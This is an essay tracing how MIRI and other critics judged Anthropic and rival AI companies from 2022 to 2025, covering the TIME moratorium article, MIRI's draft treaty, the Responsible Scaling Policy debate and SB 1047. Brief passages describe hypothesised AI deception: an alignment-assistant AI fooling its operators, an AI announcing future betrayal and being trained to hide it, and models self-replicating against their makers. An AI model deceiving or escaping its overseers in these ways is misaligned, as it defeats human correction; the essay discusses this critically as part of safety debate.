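Yudkowsky had published a still gloomier essay around April Fool's Day in 2022, saying that humanity would not solve alignment and should try to die with dignity. MIRI's side later explained that only the title and one of the answers were jokes. He measured dignity by the logarithm of humanity's odds of survival (the chance of surviving divided by the chance of not surviving). On this scale, raising the chance from one in a million to two in a million counts as much as raising it from one percent to about two percent, so people who thought survival almost impossible still had a reason to work on it.

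In this essay, Yudkowsky repeated his prediction from the chat that if DeepMind and Anthropic both held back, Facebook's AI lab would destroy the world about a year later. He counted their restraint as a more dignified way to die. He gave Olah similar credit, though he thought Olah's work would at best let somebody at DeepMind warn that a system might be planning to deceive its operators. He expected management to carry on anyway, because the evidence would be uncertain and competitors would be close behind.

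*AGI Ruin* does not mention Anthropic. In it, Yudkowsky describes DeepMind as a developer that might refuse to run a dangerous system, and the leaders of Facebook's lab as people who openly disdain all talk of safety. He was still judging companies by their character, as he had in the chat, even though he had concluded that good character would not save anyone.

### 2023: the pause letter and the TIME article

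The Future of Life Institute's open letter of March 2023 called on "all AI labs" to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. When Business Insider reported on it, 1,125 people had signed, including Elon Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. The request was based on how powerful a system was, so it applied equally to Anthropic and OpenAI.

Yudkowsky did not sign the letter. In an article for TIME on March 29, he wrote that the pause would be better than nothing and that he respected the people who had signed, but that the letter understated the danger and asked for too little. He wanted an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. Governments would shut down the large computer farms, track every GPU sold, and cap the computing power used to train any AI, lowering the cap over time as algorithms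 became more efficient. If a country outside the agreement built such a farm, he wrote, the others should be willing to destroy it by airstrike, even at some risk of nuclear war.

Yudkowsky wrote that OpenAI's plan to have a future AI do alignment work should make any sensible person panic, and that DeepMind, "the other leading AI lab", had no plan at all. Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, had boasted of making Google dance, which Yudkowsky took as a measure of how far the industry was from taking the problem seriously.

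The article does not mention Anthropic. Three months earlier Yudkowsky had thought that Anthropic, like DeepMind, had no plan, and he could easily have said so in the article. Anthropic had published its core views on March 8, which may have made that charge harder to repeat. Or he may have left the company out because few readers of a general magazine had heard of it. He did not explain the omission, and it is weak evidence that he thought better of Anthropic, since the moratorium he wanted had no exceptions.

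Yudkowsky's article is also fairly gentle with the people who build these systems. He wrote that many of them expected a catastrophe and carried on because they thought others would continue if they quit. He called this stupid and undignified, but he described it as a collective action problem, in which individually sensible choices produce a result that nobody wants. He asked the rest of humanity to help the industry out of it.

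Readers argued much more about Yudkowsky's remarks on airstrikes than about his remarks on the companies. Some took him to be calling for violence or nuclear attacks. In the following days he added notes saying that he meant lawful force under a treaty and was not proposing that anyone use nuclear weapons first. The risk he had in mind was that a nuclear power might retaliate after losing a computer farm. He conceded that most treaties bind only the countries that sign them and that striking one that had not signed would be extraordinary. He did not expect governments to adopt the plan, and he still expected everyone to die.

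In the 2021 chat he had thought that frightening the public would do little good. He gives a reason for the change in the article. Friends had told him that when people outside the industry first heard about the risk of extinction, they said that maybe nobody should build the thing. He found this saner than anything he had heard from the industry in twenty years.

### PauseAI

Joep Meindertsma, a software entrepreneur, started PauseAI in the Netherlands that spring. It held its first protest in May 2023, outside Microsoft's office in Brussels. The group kept the letter's threshold of GPT-4 but wanted an open-ended halt, enforced by treaty, instead of a six-month pause.

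At first, PauseAI seems not to have distinguished good companies from bad ones. Its threshold depends on the system, so Anthropic would have to stop at the same point as every other developer. Microsoft was a natural first target because it was OpenAI's main investor, while Anthropic was much less well known. Comparisons between the companies' safety policies came later.

### 2024: MIRI changes its work

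In January 2024 MIRI announced that it had put policy and public communication ahead of research. Bourgon, the new chief executive, said that MIRI had lost more of its hope that anyone would find a technical solution in time, and that politicians and the public had taken the danger more seriously than it expected. Yudkowsky's article had been TIME's most visited page for a week. At a US Senate forum, Chuck Schumer had opened by asking everyone for their probability of doom, and senators had taken notes. Bourgon still thought that policy work was very unlikely to save humanity, but more likely to than any other plan.

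The announcement mentions Anthropic once, and favourably. Bourgon listed, as one sign that the public conversation had improved, a one-sentence statement from 2023 that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had signed it, as had the chief executives of DeepMind and OpenAI.

Lisa Thiergart, who worked at MIRI, recorded her disagreement with the new priorities in a footnote. She thought MIRI's advantage lay in research, and that over the next one to three years it would achieve more by influencing decision makers at the companies than by hoping for substantial regulation. If she was right, it would matter a great deal which companies' leaders were willing to listen.

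MIRI (2024) published a communications strategy in May with the stated objective of convincing the major powers to shut down frontier development worldwide. Its communications manager wrote that MIRI had rejected advisers' calls to be more diplomatic. Other organisations were already making compromises, and some of their staff privately agreed with MIRI but took a weaker position in public. MIRI left protests to others, though some of its staff attended them as individuals.

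The strategy does not name any company, but it includes a request that "AI labs" work with governments to build an "off-switch", meaning the international controls on computing power and the working procedures that would let governments halt dangerous development if they later decided to. MIRI considered this request less dramatic than shutting down. A company could help build the off-switch while it kept training models, and Anthropic could have agreed to do so without giving up any part of its own strategy.

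### 2025: the book

Yudkowsky and Soares gave the argument its fullest popular form in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They qualify the title only by specifying that "it" means a superintelligence built with anything like current techniques and understanding. "Anyone" includes Anthropic, every rival company and every government.

The online supplement *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book* returns to the plans of particular people and companies. Elon Musk wants his company xAI to build an AI that seeks the truth. Yann LeCun, who long led AI research at Facebook's owner, Meta, wants AI that is submissive. OpenAI had a programme called "superalignment", which aimed to have AI systems do the work of alignment, until it collapsed amid researchers' complaints of negligence. One of the people behind it went to Anthropic, and the supplement says Anthropic now seems to treat the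 same idea as a central part of its strategy.

Their main argument against the idea is in the book. The supplement adds a second, which Yudkowsky had already made in the 2021 chat, that nobody could check the AI's work. People have made only a little progress in understanding intelligence over seventy years, so an AI able to finish the job would have to be very capable, and probably capable enough to deceive its operators. Human researchers already struggle to tell good alignment plans from bad ones, even with years to think and nobody trying to fool them. Rejecting flawed proposals wouldn't solve this, because developers might end up accepting one that was just as wrong but too complicated for them to fault.

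Yudkowsky and Soares also imagine a sillier failure, in which a young AI tells its operators plainly that it will betray them when it is stronger. The company decides that alarmist writing has contaminated the training data and trains the AI to stop saying such things.

This is the most specific criticism of Anthropic in any of these texts, and Yudkowsky had already made it about OpenAI in TIME two years earlier. In December 2022 he and Soares had praised OpenAI for publishing its plan and asked Anthropic for one. By 2025 they thought Anthropic had ended up with OpenAI's plan. They qualified this with "seems", and their only evidence was one researcher's move, so the criticism works better as an argument against the plan than as a description of Anthropic's research.

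The supplement portrays the companies as more incompetent than wicked. Yudkowsky and Soares compare them to banks, which still require passwords full of odd symbols, even though machines can guess these more easily than a few ordinary words. Nobody at the bank wants bad security, but it doesn't affect profits enough for anyone to fix it. They think no AI company has publicly presented a plan with any technical rigour that survives questioning, and they don't believe that a better one exists in private.

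### The treaty

Two months after the book, four members of MIRI's technical governance team published a draft of the agreement it calls for, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). They focus mostly on verification because they expect the parties not to trust each other. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) had already proposed a moratorium that borrowed from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons.

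The United States and China would lead a coalition and sit on an executive council, which other countries might join later. The council would limit the amount of arithmetic used in training, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Nobody could train a model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would be unrestricted. The authors estimate that the Chinese company DeepSeek used about four times the upper limit to train its R1 model, and that OpenAI used about five times the limit for a model whose weights it gave away. They admit that nobody knows what scale of training is dangerous, and they prefer to err on the low side.

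Inspectors would have to know where the chips are. Intelligence agencies and police would trace existing ones through sales records, power consumption and whistleblowers, and the coalition would track new ones from the few factories that make them. Nobody would be allowed to keep more than the equivalent of 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site. Because better algorithms could make up for smaller training runs, the coalition would also ban some research. Countries that refused to cooperate would face export controls, sanctions and, if necessary, action to disrupt their projects, which is a much milder version of Yudkowsky's proposal for airstrikes.

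Under these terms, people could still use existing models, so Anthropic could probably keep selling the Claude models it already had. Neither Anthropic nor its rivals could train more powerful ones.

The paper argues that one careful country would not be enough, with reasoning similar to Yudkowsky's about one careful company. It estimates that if the United States paused alone, it would gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. If the United States and China paused together but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the gain might be a couple of years. The paper acknowledges that a halt has drawbacks, including the loss of useful AI, the end of the American lead and some risk of authoritarian abuse, and that the political will for it does not yet exist.

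Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10 percent chance of extinction is intolerable, since governments impose strict rules on nuclear power and other industries for risks hundreds of times less likely. Readers therefore need not accept MIRI's estimate of the danger to agree with them. They quote the estimate by Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, of a 10 to 25 percent chance that something goes catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilisation, alongside similar remarks by Altman and Musk. They describe the people racing towards superintelligence, to the extent that those people worry about catastrophe, as stuck in a collective action problem.

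### What these texts claim about demand, blame and danger

All of these texts from March 2023 onwards call on every developer to stop. The 2022 essays do not, because Yudkowsky still thought a general halt was out of reach. People can support a halt without sharing MIRI's reasons for it. Scher and colleagues point out that those who worry only about unemployment, war or misuse could also support one.

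The texts do not blame all developers equally. In 2022 Yudkowsky thought much worse of Facebook's lab than of DeepMind or Anthropic, and in TIME he accused OpenAI, DeepMind and Microsoft of different things. He comes closest to a general verdict in a revision of *AGI Ruin* on MIRI's site, where he wrote that nobody who aims to build AGI looks for flaws in their plans as diligently as engineers double-check an ordinary bridge. He added that there was some noise about keeping the bridge in the correct hands and none about how strong the steel had to be. He didn't name Anthropic, but the second remark fits it well, because its case for its own existence is partly about who controls AI. This general criticism still allows for some companies being much worse than others.

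On danger, the texts claim only that a superintelligence built with today's methods would be about equally deadly whoever built it. Yudkowsky thought some companies were more likely than others to build one first, and his 2022 scenarios mostly had DeepMind in the lead and Facebook close behind.

Even the claim of equal deadliness depends on the risk being very high. In the LessWrong thread *When AI Builds Itself*, a commenter argued that if doom is nearly certain, a company should stop racing, because winning would make matters neither better nor worse. But if the chance is between 1 and 80 percent, and a company's advantage in alignment outweighs the speed it adds to the race, it should try to stay ahead. In an invented example, a careless winner would bring a 40 percent chance of catastrophe and a careful one 20 percent, while the careful company's presence in the race would add 5 points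 to either figure. The careful company should then compete if it is likely enough to win. If the figures are 99 and 97 percent, it should stay out.

By arguing from a 10 percent risk, Scher and colleagues make the treaty easier to accept but give up the claim that it doesn't matter who the developer is. Amodei could agree that the world should stop and still say that somebody careful should lead until it does. MIRI has two answers. The first is Soares's view, as MIRI's side once summarised it, that a company that stops advancing AI gives everyone more time even if no other company follows. The second comes from the thread about the 2024 strategy, where MIRI's side warned against telling governments that the main danger is bad people controlling AI. Anyone who believes this will conclude that the good people should hurry, and MIRI thinks it very unlikely that anyone could control the first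 superintelligence.

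## Better than its rivals and still inadequate: judgments of 2023–2024

MIRI wanted a worldwide stop, but it still compared the companies. In October 2023 Soares reviewed the safety policies of six AI companies, ranked Anthropic's first and gave all six an F. Many other critics took a similar view over the following year. Most of their arguments started from the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which Anthropic had published in September 2023.

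### How the first Responsible Scaling Policy worked

The first version took effect on September 19, 2023. The general idea came from Christiano and his colleagues at ARC Evals, a group that tested models for dangerous abilities and advised Anthropic on the details. Anthropic (2023) limited the policy to catastrophes that an AI model causes directly, on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The policy covered two kinds, those in which people use a model to build weapons or attack computer networks, and those in which a model spreads by itself and acts against its makers' wishes.

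Anthropic sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASL), loosely based on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs. ASL-1 covers systems that obviously can't cause a catastrophe, such as a chess program. Anthropic put Claude 2, then its best model, at ASL-2, which covers models that show early signs of dangerous abilities but are still too unreliable to be much help. A model reaches ASL-3 if it substantially raises the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks, or if it succeeds at half of a set of tasks that test for early signs that it can copy itself and survive without human help. Anthropic left ASL-4 undefined, but promised to define it before training any ASL-3 model.

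Each level has separate safeguards for possessing a model and for letting people use it. Before training an ASL-3 model, Anthropic would have to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained network) well enough that criminals and terrorists probably couldn't steal them and a state could do so only at significant expense. Anthropic could then release the model only if experts spent dozens of hours on each dangerous subject and failed to get help from it that could lead to a catastrophe.

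Anthropic would test a model for signs of the next level whenever its "effective compute" had grown fourfold, and also every three months. Effective compute is roughly the computing power that training would have needed without any improvement in methods, so better methods also increase it. Anthropic designed the tests to give warning about sixfold growth before the model became dangerous. Because this margin is larger than fourfold, a model should not be able to cross it between tests.

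If a model triggered a warning test before the safeguards were ready, Anthropic would pause training and check for a false alarm. If the alarm was false, it would write better tests and resume training. Otherwise it would resume only after defining the next safety level and putting the safeguards in place. If the model had already passed the threshold, Anthropic would lock away the weights and consider deleting them. It promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. Customers could keep using existing models during a pause.

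Anthropic's rules had an exception for extreme emergencies. If, for example, a rogue state was scaling AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and AI could help to stop it, Anthropic might loosen the rules after consulting governments.

*Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic's submission to the British government, called the company's commitment to pause perhaps the most notable part of its policy. The commitment did not depend on what rivals did, so in that respect it was stronger than the conditional pause that protesters later asked for. But Anthropic would run the tests and decide which alarms were false, and its board could change the rules. One LessWrong reader asked who would carry out the "thorough analysis" of an alarm, given how much profit would depend on the result.

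### An F for everyone

Before its AI Safety Summit in November 2023, the British government asked seven companies to describe their safety policies in nine areas. Soares assessed the responses in MIRI's *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policy requests and responses* (2023), with help from Matthew Gray, who had read the answers more closely. Soares and Gray left out Inflection, a late addition to the list.

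Soares thought there was no such thing as responsible scaling at the time, because any technical work that brought smarter-than-human AI closer carried an unacceptable risk. He still thought it was good for companies to write down the conditions under which they would pause, as a first step towards not advancing at all. But he objected that even the most conscientious companies planned to keep building stronger systems by default, unless something vague went wrong. He would have felt much better about companies that planned to stay where they were unless they really needed to go on, and that specified what would count as a need. He called the existing arrangement a recipe for disaster, though a more dignified one than scaling without admitting the problem.

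He gave the government's nine areas mild approval. He considered dangerous-capability tests harmless, and useful mainly because they might make it obvious sooner that a shutdown was necessary. He wanted companies to guard their weights and stop publishing their methods. He was more doubtful about asking them to "identify and address" emerging risks, because the phrase implied they could fix each fault as it appeared and carry on. He expected anyone who paid careful attention to conclude eventually that the whole current approach to AI could not scale safely.

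He thought governments had more important things to do than collect company policies. They should adopt the limits on computing power and chips that Yudkowsky had already proposed, halt the development of better chips, and appoint independent actuaries to estimate the risk that each company imposed on everyone else, so that nobody had to rely on the company's own estimate. They also needed a plan for when the leading companies said they could not safely continue and smaller groups were close behind. Anthropic's policy touched on that problem only in its emergency exception, which would have allowed the company to go faster.

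Soares ranked Anthropic first, with OpenAI close behind, DeepMind and Microsoft well behind them, then Amazon and finally Meta. His reason for preferring Anthropic to OpenAI was fairly slight. Anthropic seemed to take the possibility of ASL-4 more seriously and to "give it more lip service", and he said he might have missed something in OpenAI's answer. He thought no company met a standard of "basic sanity / minimal adequacy", though Anthropic and OpenAI met a far lower one by paying lip service to many of the right ideals. In a footnote he gave every company an F, adding that some got a much higher F than others.

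Gray rated Anthropic and OpenAI about equally. He thought OpenAI's plan to solve the alignment of superintelligence in four years was wildly unrealistic, but he liked that it was specific enough to fail. He called Anthropic "aspirational" about security because it could only point to its calls for better security, while Amazon could describe what it had already done. Gray also persuaded Soares to move DeepMind above Microsoft, which had not mentioned catastrophes.

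*AI Safety Policies*, from Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, marked the same answers and gave Anthropic 82 percent and DeepMind 75 percent. Anthropic did especially well on scaling because it was the only company that had published a policy, but it lost marks for apparently misunderstanding a question about training data. The Cambridge reviewers asked whether companies had done what the government requested, while Soares asked whether doing it would keep people alive, so a company could get 82 percent from one and an F from the other. Both marked written answers, and Gray pointed out that a serious judgment would have to look at what the companies had done.

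### Is a scaling policy a kind of pause?

Hubinger, who had left MIRI for Anthropic, helped draft the RSP. In October 2023 he defended such policies in *RSPs are pauses done right*. He was glad that people were campaigning for a pause, but thought they had no coherent policy to offer. He argued that anybody who wants a pause must have some idea of when it should end, and could ask for that condition to go into an RSP.

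Much of his case rests on the point that researchers can test fairly reliably whether a model could do something dangerous, by training it to try its best, but don't know how to test whether it would choose to. A company writing an honest RSP therefore has to say that nobody yet knows what would prove a model safe once it is strong enough to take over from people. Hubinger hoped that interpretability would provide the proof by then, and that governments would meanwhile turn the companies' promises into law. Companies that didn't understand their models well enough to prove them safe would then be unable to go further and would have to move their resources into interpretability.

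He offered this as one way things could go well, without predicting it. He thought it was more achievable than an immediate stop because companies and governments give up future profits more easily than present ones. It could lead to a permanent stop if governments set thresholds that nobody could meet.

Simeon Campos, who worked on technical standards for AI and had been studying nuclear safety, replied with *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong*. He wrote that other dangerous industries first decide how much risk is acceptable and then show that they are below that level. American regulators, for example, require that a nuclear reactor's core be damaged no more than once in 10,000 years. Anthropic had set no such limit. It had written that an ASL-3 model was "unlikely" to survive on its own in the real world, without saying whether that meant one chance in ten or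 one in a thousand. Campos asked forecasters and safety researchers he knew for the yearly chance that an ASL-3 system would cause human extinction, and got answers above 1 percent and as high as 5 percent. Anthropic had published no estimate to compare with these informal answers.

He also objected to what he called the "white knight clause", which lets a company race ahead if it is worried about worse companies. He argued that such a clause makes the commitment meaningless, because every company thinks it is one of the good ones, though he acknowledged that Anthropic had adopted only a weak version. He wanted the policies renamed "Voluntary Safety Commitments", since "responsible scaling" assumes the scaling is responsible, and he suggested that companies promise to adopt sufficient measures if all their large competitors did.

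Hubinger found this frustrating, because he agreed that the existing policies were insufficient. He thought the question was whether they would make better regulation easier to pass later, and he expected plenty of chances as AI became more important to the economy. Campos thought there was too little time for that, and feared politicians would accept a version that promised safety without trade-offs.

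Other supporters of RSPs also wanted more than RSPs. Christiano wrote in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* that Anthropic's policy reduced risk and made a pause more likely, but that voluntary promises were no substitute for law. Holden Karnofsky, in *We're not ready*, described a pause that might reasonably last for decades, and he considered RSPs a good compromise with people who did not share his views. Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president and co-founded the foundation that gives away much of Moskovitz's money.

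Some campaigners for a halt thought compromises like this were dishonest. They accused people in AI safety of privately believing that all progress towards AGI should stop, but praising RSPs much more loudly in public. They said this led politicians to conclude that a stop was an extreme idea. A gentler critic said he would have been more sympathetic if supporters had said that a moratorium would be great and an RSP might be useful in the meantime. Hubinger replied that he definitely agreed. Another reader of *RSPs are pauses done right* doubted Hubinger's premise that a concrete request is better than a vague one, because people who fill in blanks under pressure may start to mistake a completed form for understanding. In the dialogue *What's up with "Responsible Scaling Policies"?*, one participant described Anthropic's RSP as an IOU on the most important questions.

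At the start of 2025 a reviewer of Hubinger's essay noted that Anthropic still had not added its requirements for ASL-4, well over a year after the policy came out. The reviewer thought RSPs might be pauses done right if international regulation enforced them, but not if they were voluntary. Hubinger answered that regulation had always been the second step of his plan. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 that May, and in *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* a critic complained that the company had dropped its promise to define ASL-4 first without highlighting this in its public list of changes. Anthropic replaced the whole policy in February 2026.

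Hubinger was right that the idea would spread. By December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), twelve companies had published similar policies. The harder part of his plan was for governments to make the policies binding before they were needed, and Campos's pessimism about that has held up better.

### Had Anthropic promised not to advance the frontier?

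Anthropic released Claude in March 2023, despite the anonymous appeal not to. It had held the model back the year before, and said it was deploying Claude now that the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. Many people took this to mean that Anthropic would always let somebody else go first.

Anthropic's public statements suggested that it would stay behind the frontier but did not promise this. On a Future of Life Institute podcast, Amodei said that Anthropic shouldn't be racing ahead or building much bigger models than other organisations, and should do its safety work on models "reasonably close to state of the art". Zac Hatfield-Dodds, an Anthropic employee, wrote that the company wanted to avoid making things worse by advancing capabilities. But in a leaked presentation for investors, Anthropic predicted that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would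 be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up". The RSP also allowed Anthropic to build models as powerful as it liked if its safeguards kept pace.

Anthropic announced Claude 3 on March 4, 2024. It said that Opus, the largest version, outperformed its peers on most common tests, and that being at the frontier was the most effective way to steer AI towards good results. In the LessWrong thread *Anthropic release Claude 3, claims greater than GPT-4*, readers found that Anthropic had compared Opus with the original GPT-4, by then a year old. A newer GPT-4 beat Opus on every test for which both models had scores. One reader thought Anthropic had been misleading whether or not Opus beat its rivals, because if it didn't, the advertising was wrong, and if it did, Anthropic had let people believe something false about its plans. Another, who had said that Claude 3 did not substantially advance the frontier,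 used it for a day and decided that it advanced the frontier at least a little.

The stronger claims about a promise come from private conversations. Moskovitz, an early investor, got the impression from talking to Amodei that Anthropic had committed "to not meaningfully advance the frontier with a launch". After this became public, Gwern said that he too had discussed the subject with Amodei at some length, in October 2022. He understood that Anthropic would build models at or beyond the frontier for research but release only the second-best, and would wait for another company to raise the standard before catching up. He thought the first two versions of Claude fitted this. A critic later reported that Nishad Singh, a former FTX executive, had the same impression.

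Hubinger, by contrast, recalled that when he was trying to understand the company's strategy before he joined, he never got the idea that Anthropic would avoid advancing the state of the art. He understood that it would think carefully about when to release things and would push capabilities where its safety work needed them. He said the RSP had since made the strategy more definite. Several other employees told a LessWrong writer that holding back had never been an explicit commitment, though it might have been the company's practice for a while.

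Two people who spoke with Amodei separately agree on what he told them, which is good evidence that he talked about holding back releases. Their recollections are weaker evidence that he promised to do so, and nobody in these discussions produced a written promise. In *Anthropic AI made the right call*, a thread defending the release, a commenter who tried to set out the charge noted that senior staff had supposedly given others the same assurance but that "nobody has quotes". It is also unclear whether Moskovitz's conversation took place before the RSP came out. One reader guessed that Anthropic had meant to hold back but changed its mind after ChatGPT's success in late 2022. This would fit most of the recollections, but it would also mean that Anthropic abandoned the plan without telling the people relying on it.

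One commenter argued that Amodei could not honestly have told investors that Anthropic would get too far ahead to catch while telling Moskovitz that it would never get meaningfully ahead. Gwern saw no contradiction, arguing that if two companies have much better models than anyone else, they can hold back their best work and release it whenever a newcomer threatens them, so newcomers give up. Anthropic could therefore be uncatchable without ever releasing the best model. The commenter doubted that anyone had raised billions of dollars on such a plan. Gwern replied that OpenAI had raised more while advising investors to think of their money as a donation.

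Three months later, a writer complained in a piece titled *Claude 3.5 Sonnet* that Anthropic still had not clarified its commitments. The writer agreed that Anthropic had made no hard public promise and had only given a definite impression of one around 2022.

That impression had helped Anthropic, because engineers who worry about AI would rather work for a company that isn't racing. One reader said a company should not be able to benefit from an ambiguity and then escape the consequences. Gwern, who sometimes shared ideas with Anthropic, said he would probably stop for a while and admitted that he should have read the RSP more carefully.

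Pause advocates had never thought that staying slightly behind its rivals was enough for Anthropic. In *Anthropic Announces new S.O.T.A. Claude 3* (2024), one advocate argued that even if Anthropic needed to stay in the race, it could still call on governments to enforce a worldwide pause, try to agree with other companies to slow down, and warn the public that AI might soon automate all office jobs. The advocate called RSPs "nice, but not sufficient".

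### SB 1047 and the way Anthropic talked about risk

California's legislature gave Anthropic a chance to support binding rules in 2024. Senate Bill 1047, by Senator Scott Wiener, would have required developers to test their most powerful models for hazardous capabilities and take steps against catastrophes. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #40* listed several changes that Anthropic requested. Anthropic wanted the state to impose penalties only after harm or when there was an imminent risk to public safety. It also wanted to remove a planned state agency for frontier models, rules that made sellers of large amounts of computing power identify their customers, and references to perjury. The Center's sister organisation sponsored the bill, so the newsletter was hardly neutral, but its list is specific. Wiener amended the bill in August, partly in response to Anthropic's requests.

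Amodei then wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the benefits of the amended bill probably outweighed its costs, though he wasn't certain. Newsom vetoed it in September, objecting that it was not comprehensive enough, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #42*.

Critics found it hard to square this with the plan that Hubinger had described, in which voluntary policies lead to compulsory ones. One had written to Anthropic employees about it while the bill was pending. Anthropic argued that nobody yet knew how to write a good safety plan, so the state should not prescribe one, but it also wanted a company's liability for a catastrophe to depend on how good its plan had been. The critic could not find an explanation for holding both positions that wasn't cynical. The limit on penalties also mattered a great deal to anyone who accepted MIRI's argument that the first serious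 failure could kill everybody, because a lawsuit afterward might be impossible.

A defender could answer that Anthropic's changes made the bill easier to pass and that a hesitant endorsement was better than opposition. The critics mostly asked why a company that had called for regulation was negotiating like the others. *What is up with Anthropic's public communications?* criticized Anthropic because its spokesman kept warning about overregulation and the company had just joined TechNet, a trade group that opposed the bill. It said a responsible developer would be telling the public about racing and superintelligence, and preparing governments to step in quickly.

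Bensinger made a related complaint in 2024 about Jack Clark, the Anthropic co-founder who was its main voice on policy. He thought Clark's public remarks left out how soon the company expected the danger. He explained the objection more fully when he later found that Amodei had done the same. Amodei had told lawmakers that long-term risks were too abstract and distant to tackle easily, and that it might be best to practise on more immediate ones. Bensinger thought nobody who expected enormously powerful AI within a few years could justify calling its risks distant.

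Clark has written that he finds these questions very difficult because, for instance, describing a particular misuse in detail may give somebody the idea. He thought companies should be more open about such trade-offs and work out the answers in a wider conversation. The risk of giving people ideas is a fair reason to be vague about how to make a weapon, but it doesn't explain being vague about dates. Bensinger was asking Anthropic to tell legislators what its own leaders believed, which did not require Clark to accept MIRI's view that alignment is nearly hopeless.

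## The case that Anthropic does more harm than its rivals

Most critics in 2023 and 2024 thought Anthropic was the least bad of the AI companies. Some people have since concluded that its good reputation is itself harmful, because people will help a company they consider careful to do things they would resist from a company they distrust.

Critics who make this case argue that engineers who would refuse to build stronger models for OpenAI build them for Anthropic, and that the way Anthropic talks about AI makes officials and the public worry less about it. They also argue that Anthropic's lobbying leads to weaker laws, and that dangerous AI arrives sooner because Anthropic is in the race. Each claim compares the real world with one without Anthropic, which nobody can observe, so the evidence is mostly indirect.

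Remmelt Ellen and Mikhail Samin made the longest versions of this case in 2025, and neither thought Anthropic behaved worse than OpenAI. Ellen wrote that Anthropic had definitely been less reckless about releasing models, and Samin wrote that the other leading companies were even worse. Both objected to what a company can do once people trust it.

### The founders and the speed of the race

Ellen is an organiser of AI Safety Camp, which helps newcomers start doing research. In 2025 he published a long history of Anthropic's founders. He called them moderate accelerationists because he thought they had been speeding up AI since before Anthropic existed. Much of his evidence comes from a book about OpenAI by the journalist Karen Hao.

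According to Hao, Amodei argued at OpenAI in 2019 that the company should enlarge its language models as fast as it could but not release them immediately. This would give OpenAI a lead over less careful competitors and time to make the models safe. Some of his colleagues wanted to scale up more gradually. Amodei wanted to train GPT-3 on all ten thousand chips of a new Microsoft supercomputer, at a time when researchers thought a few dozen chips was a lot, and OpenAI's other leaders backed him. OpenAI soon sold access to GPT-3, which Amodei had not intended, and researchers at other companies noticed what it could do.

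This is an awkward precedent for Anthropic because its founders had already tried building the most powerful model in order to be careful with it, and someone else decided what to do with it.

Ellen also disputes the excuse that another company would have done the same soon anyway. Google invented the transformer, the design behind all these models, but even after GPT-3 its head of AI research could not persuade its executives to invest much more in language models. They changed their minds only after ChatGPT. Ellen guesses that OpenAI brought a product like ChatGPT forward by at least a few years. Google's hesitation is a good reason to think OpenAI did bring it forward, even though the number is uncertain.

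He compares the founders to a conservator who snaps the handles off rare Roman vases and then asks for money to "put vase safety first", arguing that vandals will reach the vases eventually.

Nearly all of this happened at OpenAI, so it is a better reason to blame Anthropic's founders than to think Anthropic is more dangerous than OpenAI. Ellen has less evidence about what Anthropic did afterward. He objects that it built AI agents that write code and operate computers, which safety researchers would have warned against ten years earlier. But he concedes that none of its releases up to then had been a major advance on the best existing models.

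Jaan Tallinn, who led Anthropic's first funding round, replied in the comments. He said critics wrongly assume that AI would have come much more slowly without his money. He argued that prominent founders have no trouble raising funds, and that without him Anthropic would have taken the money from venture capitalists. His policy is to invest in AI and spend the proceeds on AI safety, so he has the most to give when AI is advancing quickly and the need is greatest.

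Tallinn accepted that the criticism was fair if one thinks of investing as a policy that many similar people follow together. He also thought it plausible that having sympathetic investors had helped Anthropic recruit at first. Wei Dai, a computer scientist and longtime writer on AI risk, had turned down a chance to invest because he didn't want to signal approval of Anthropic's plans or become biased in its favour. Tallinn said the same worry had made him hesitate, and that he had discussed it with Soares and Yudkowsky in a call around that time. He did not say what they advised. A world in which he had declined to invest did not seem obviously better to him.

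### Engineers who would not work anywhere else

Samin, who runs two small nonprofits, the AI Governance and Safety Institute and the AI Safety and Governance Fund, has made the claim about recruitment most directly. He wrote that dozens of people worked on capabilities at Anthropic because they thought having it at the frontier was good for the world, and would not do the same work at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. He thinks they are wrong, and that Anthropic's presence in the race makes everyone's death both more likely and sooner.

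Such people surely exist, since Nolan reports that most of Anthropic's early employees came from the AI safety community. But "dozens" is Samin's own estimate. A survey asking Anthropic's engineers where else they would be willing to work could test it.

The usual defence of anyone in the race, that somebody else would do the work instead, is unusually weak here because these engineers would by definition otherwise be doing something else. Bensinger made a similar point about effective altruists in general. He is normally sceptical that any one group made the race much worse, but he thought effective altruists had such an unusual combination of traits that it was harder to say someone else would have taken their place.

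Elmore of PauseAI US sides with Samin. She condemns working for AI companies and makes no exception for Anthropic, though many people who worry about AI do. Ellen complained that 80,000 Hours, a careers service connected with effective altruism, still recommended Anthropic, though Buck Shlegeris, who runs the alignment organisation Redwood Research, pointed out that the service listed only jobs with some loose connection to safety. If Samin is right about recruitment, Anthropic is the worst company to make an exception for, because few engineers who worry about AI are tempted to work at Meta.

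The best reply came from a reader of Ellen's essay, who argued that people overrate the value of slowing AI down a little. If everyone who fears AI refuses to build it, the reader argued, the main effect is to leave the work to people who don't fear it, and any delay is secondary. The reader thought the delay would have to be enormous to make that worthwhile. MIRI's supporters can answer that it hardly matters who builds a superintelligence if nobody knows how to align one.

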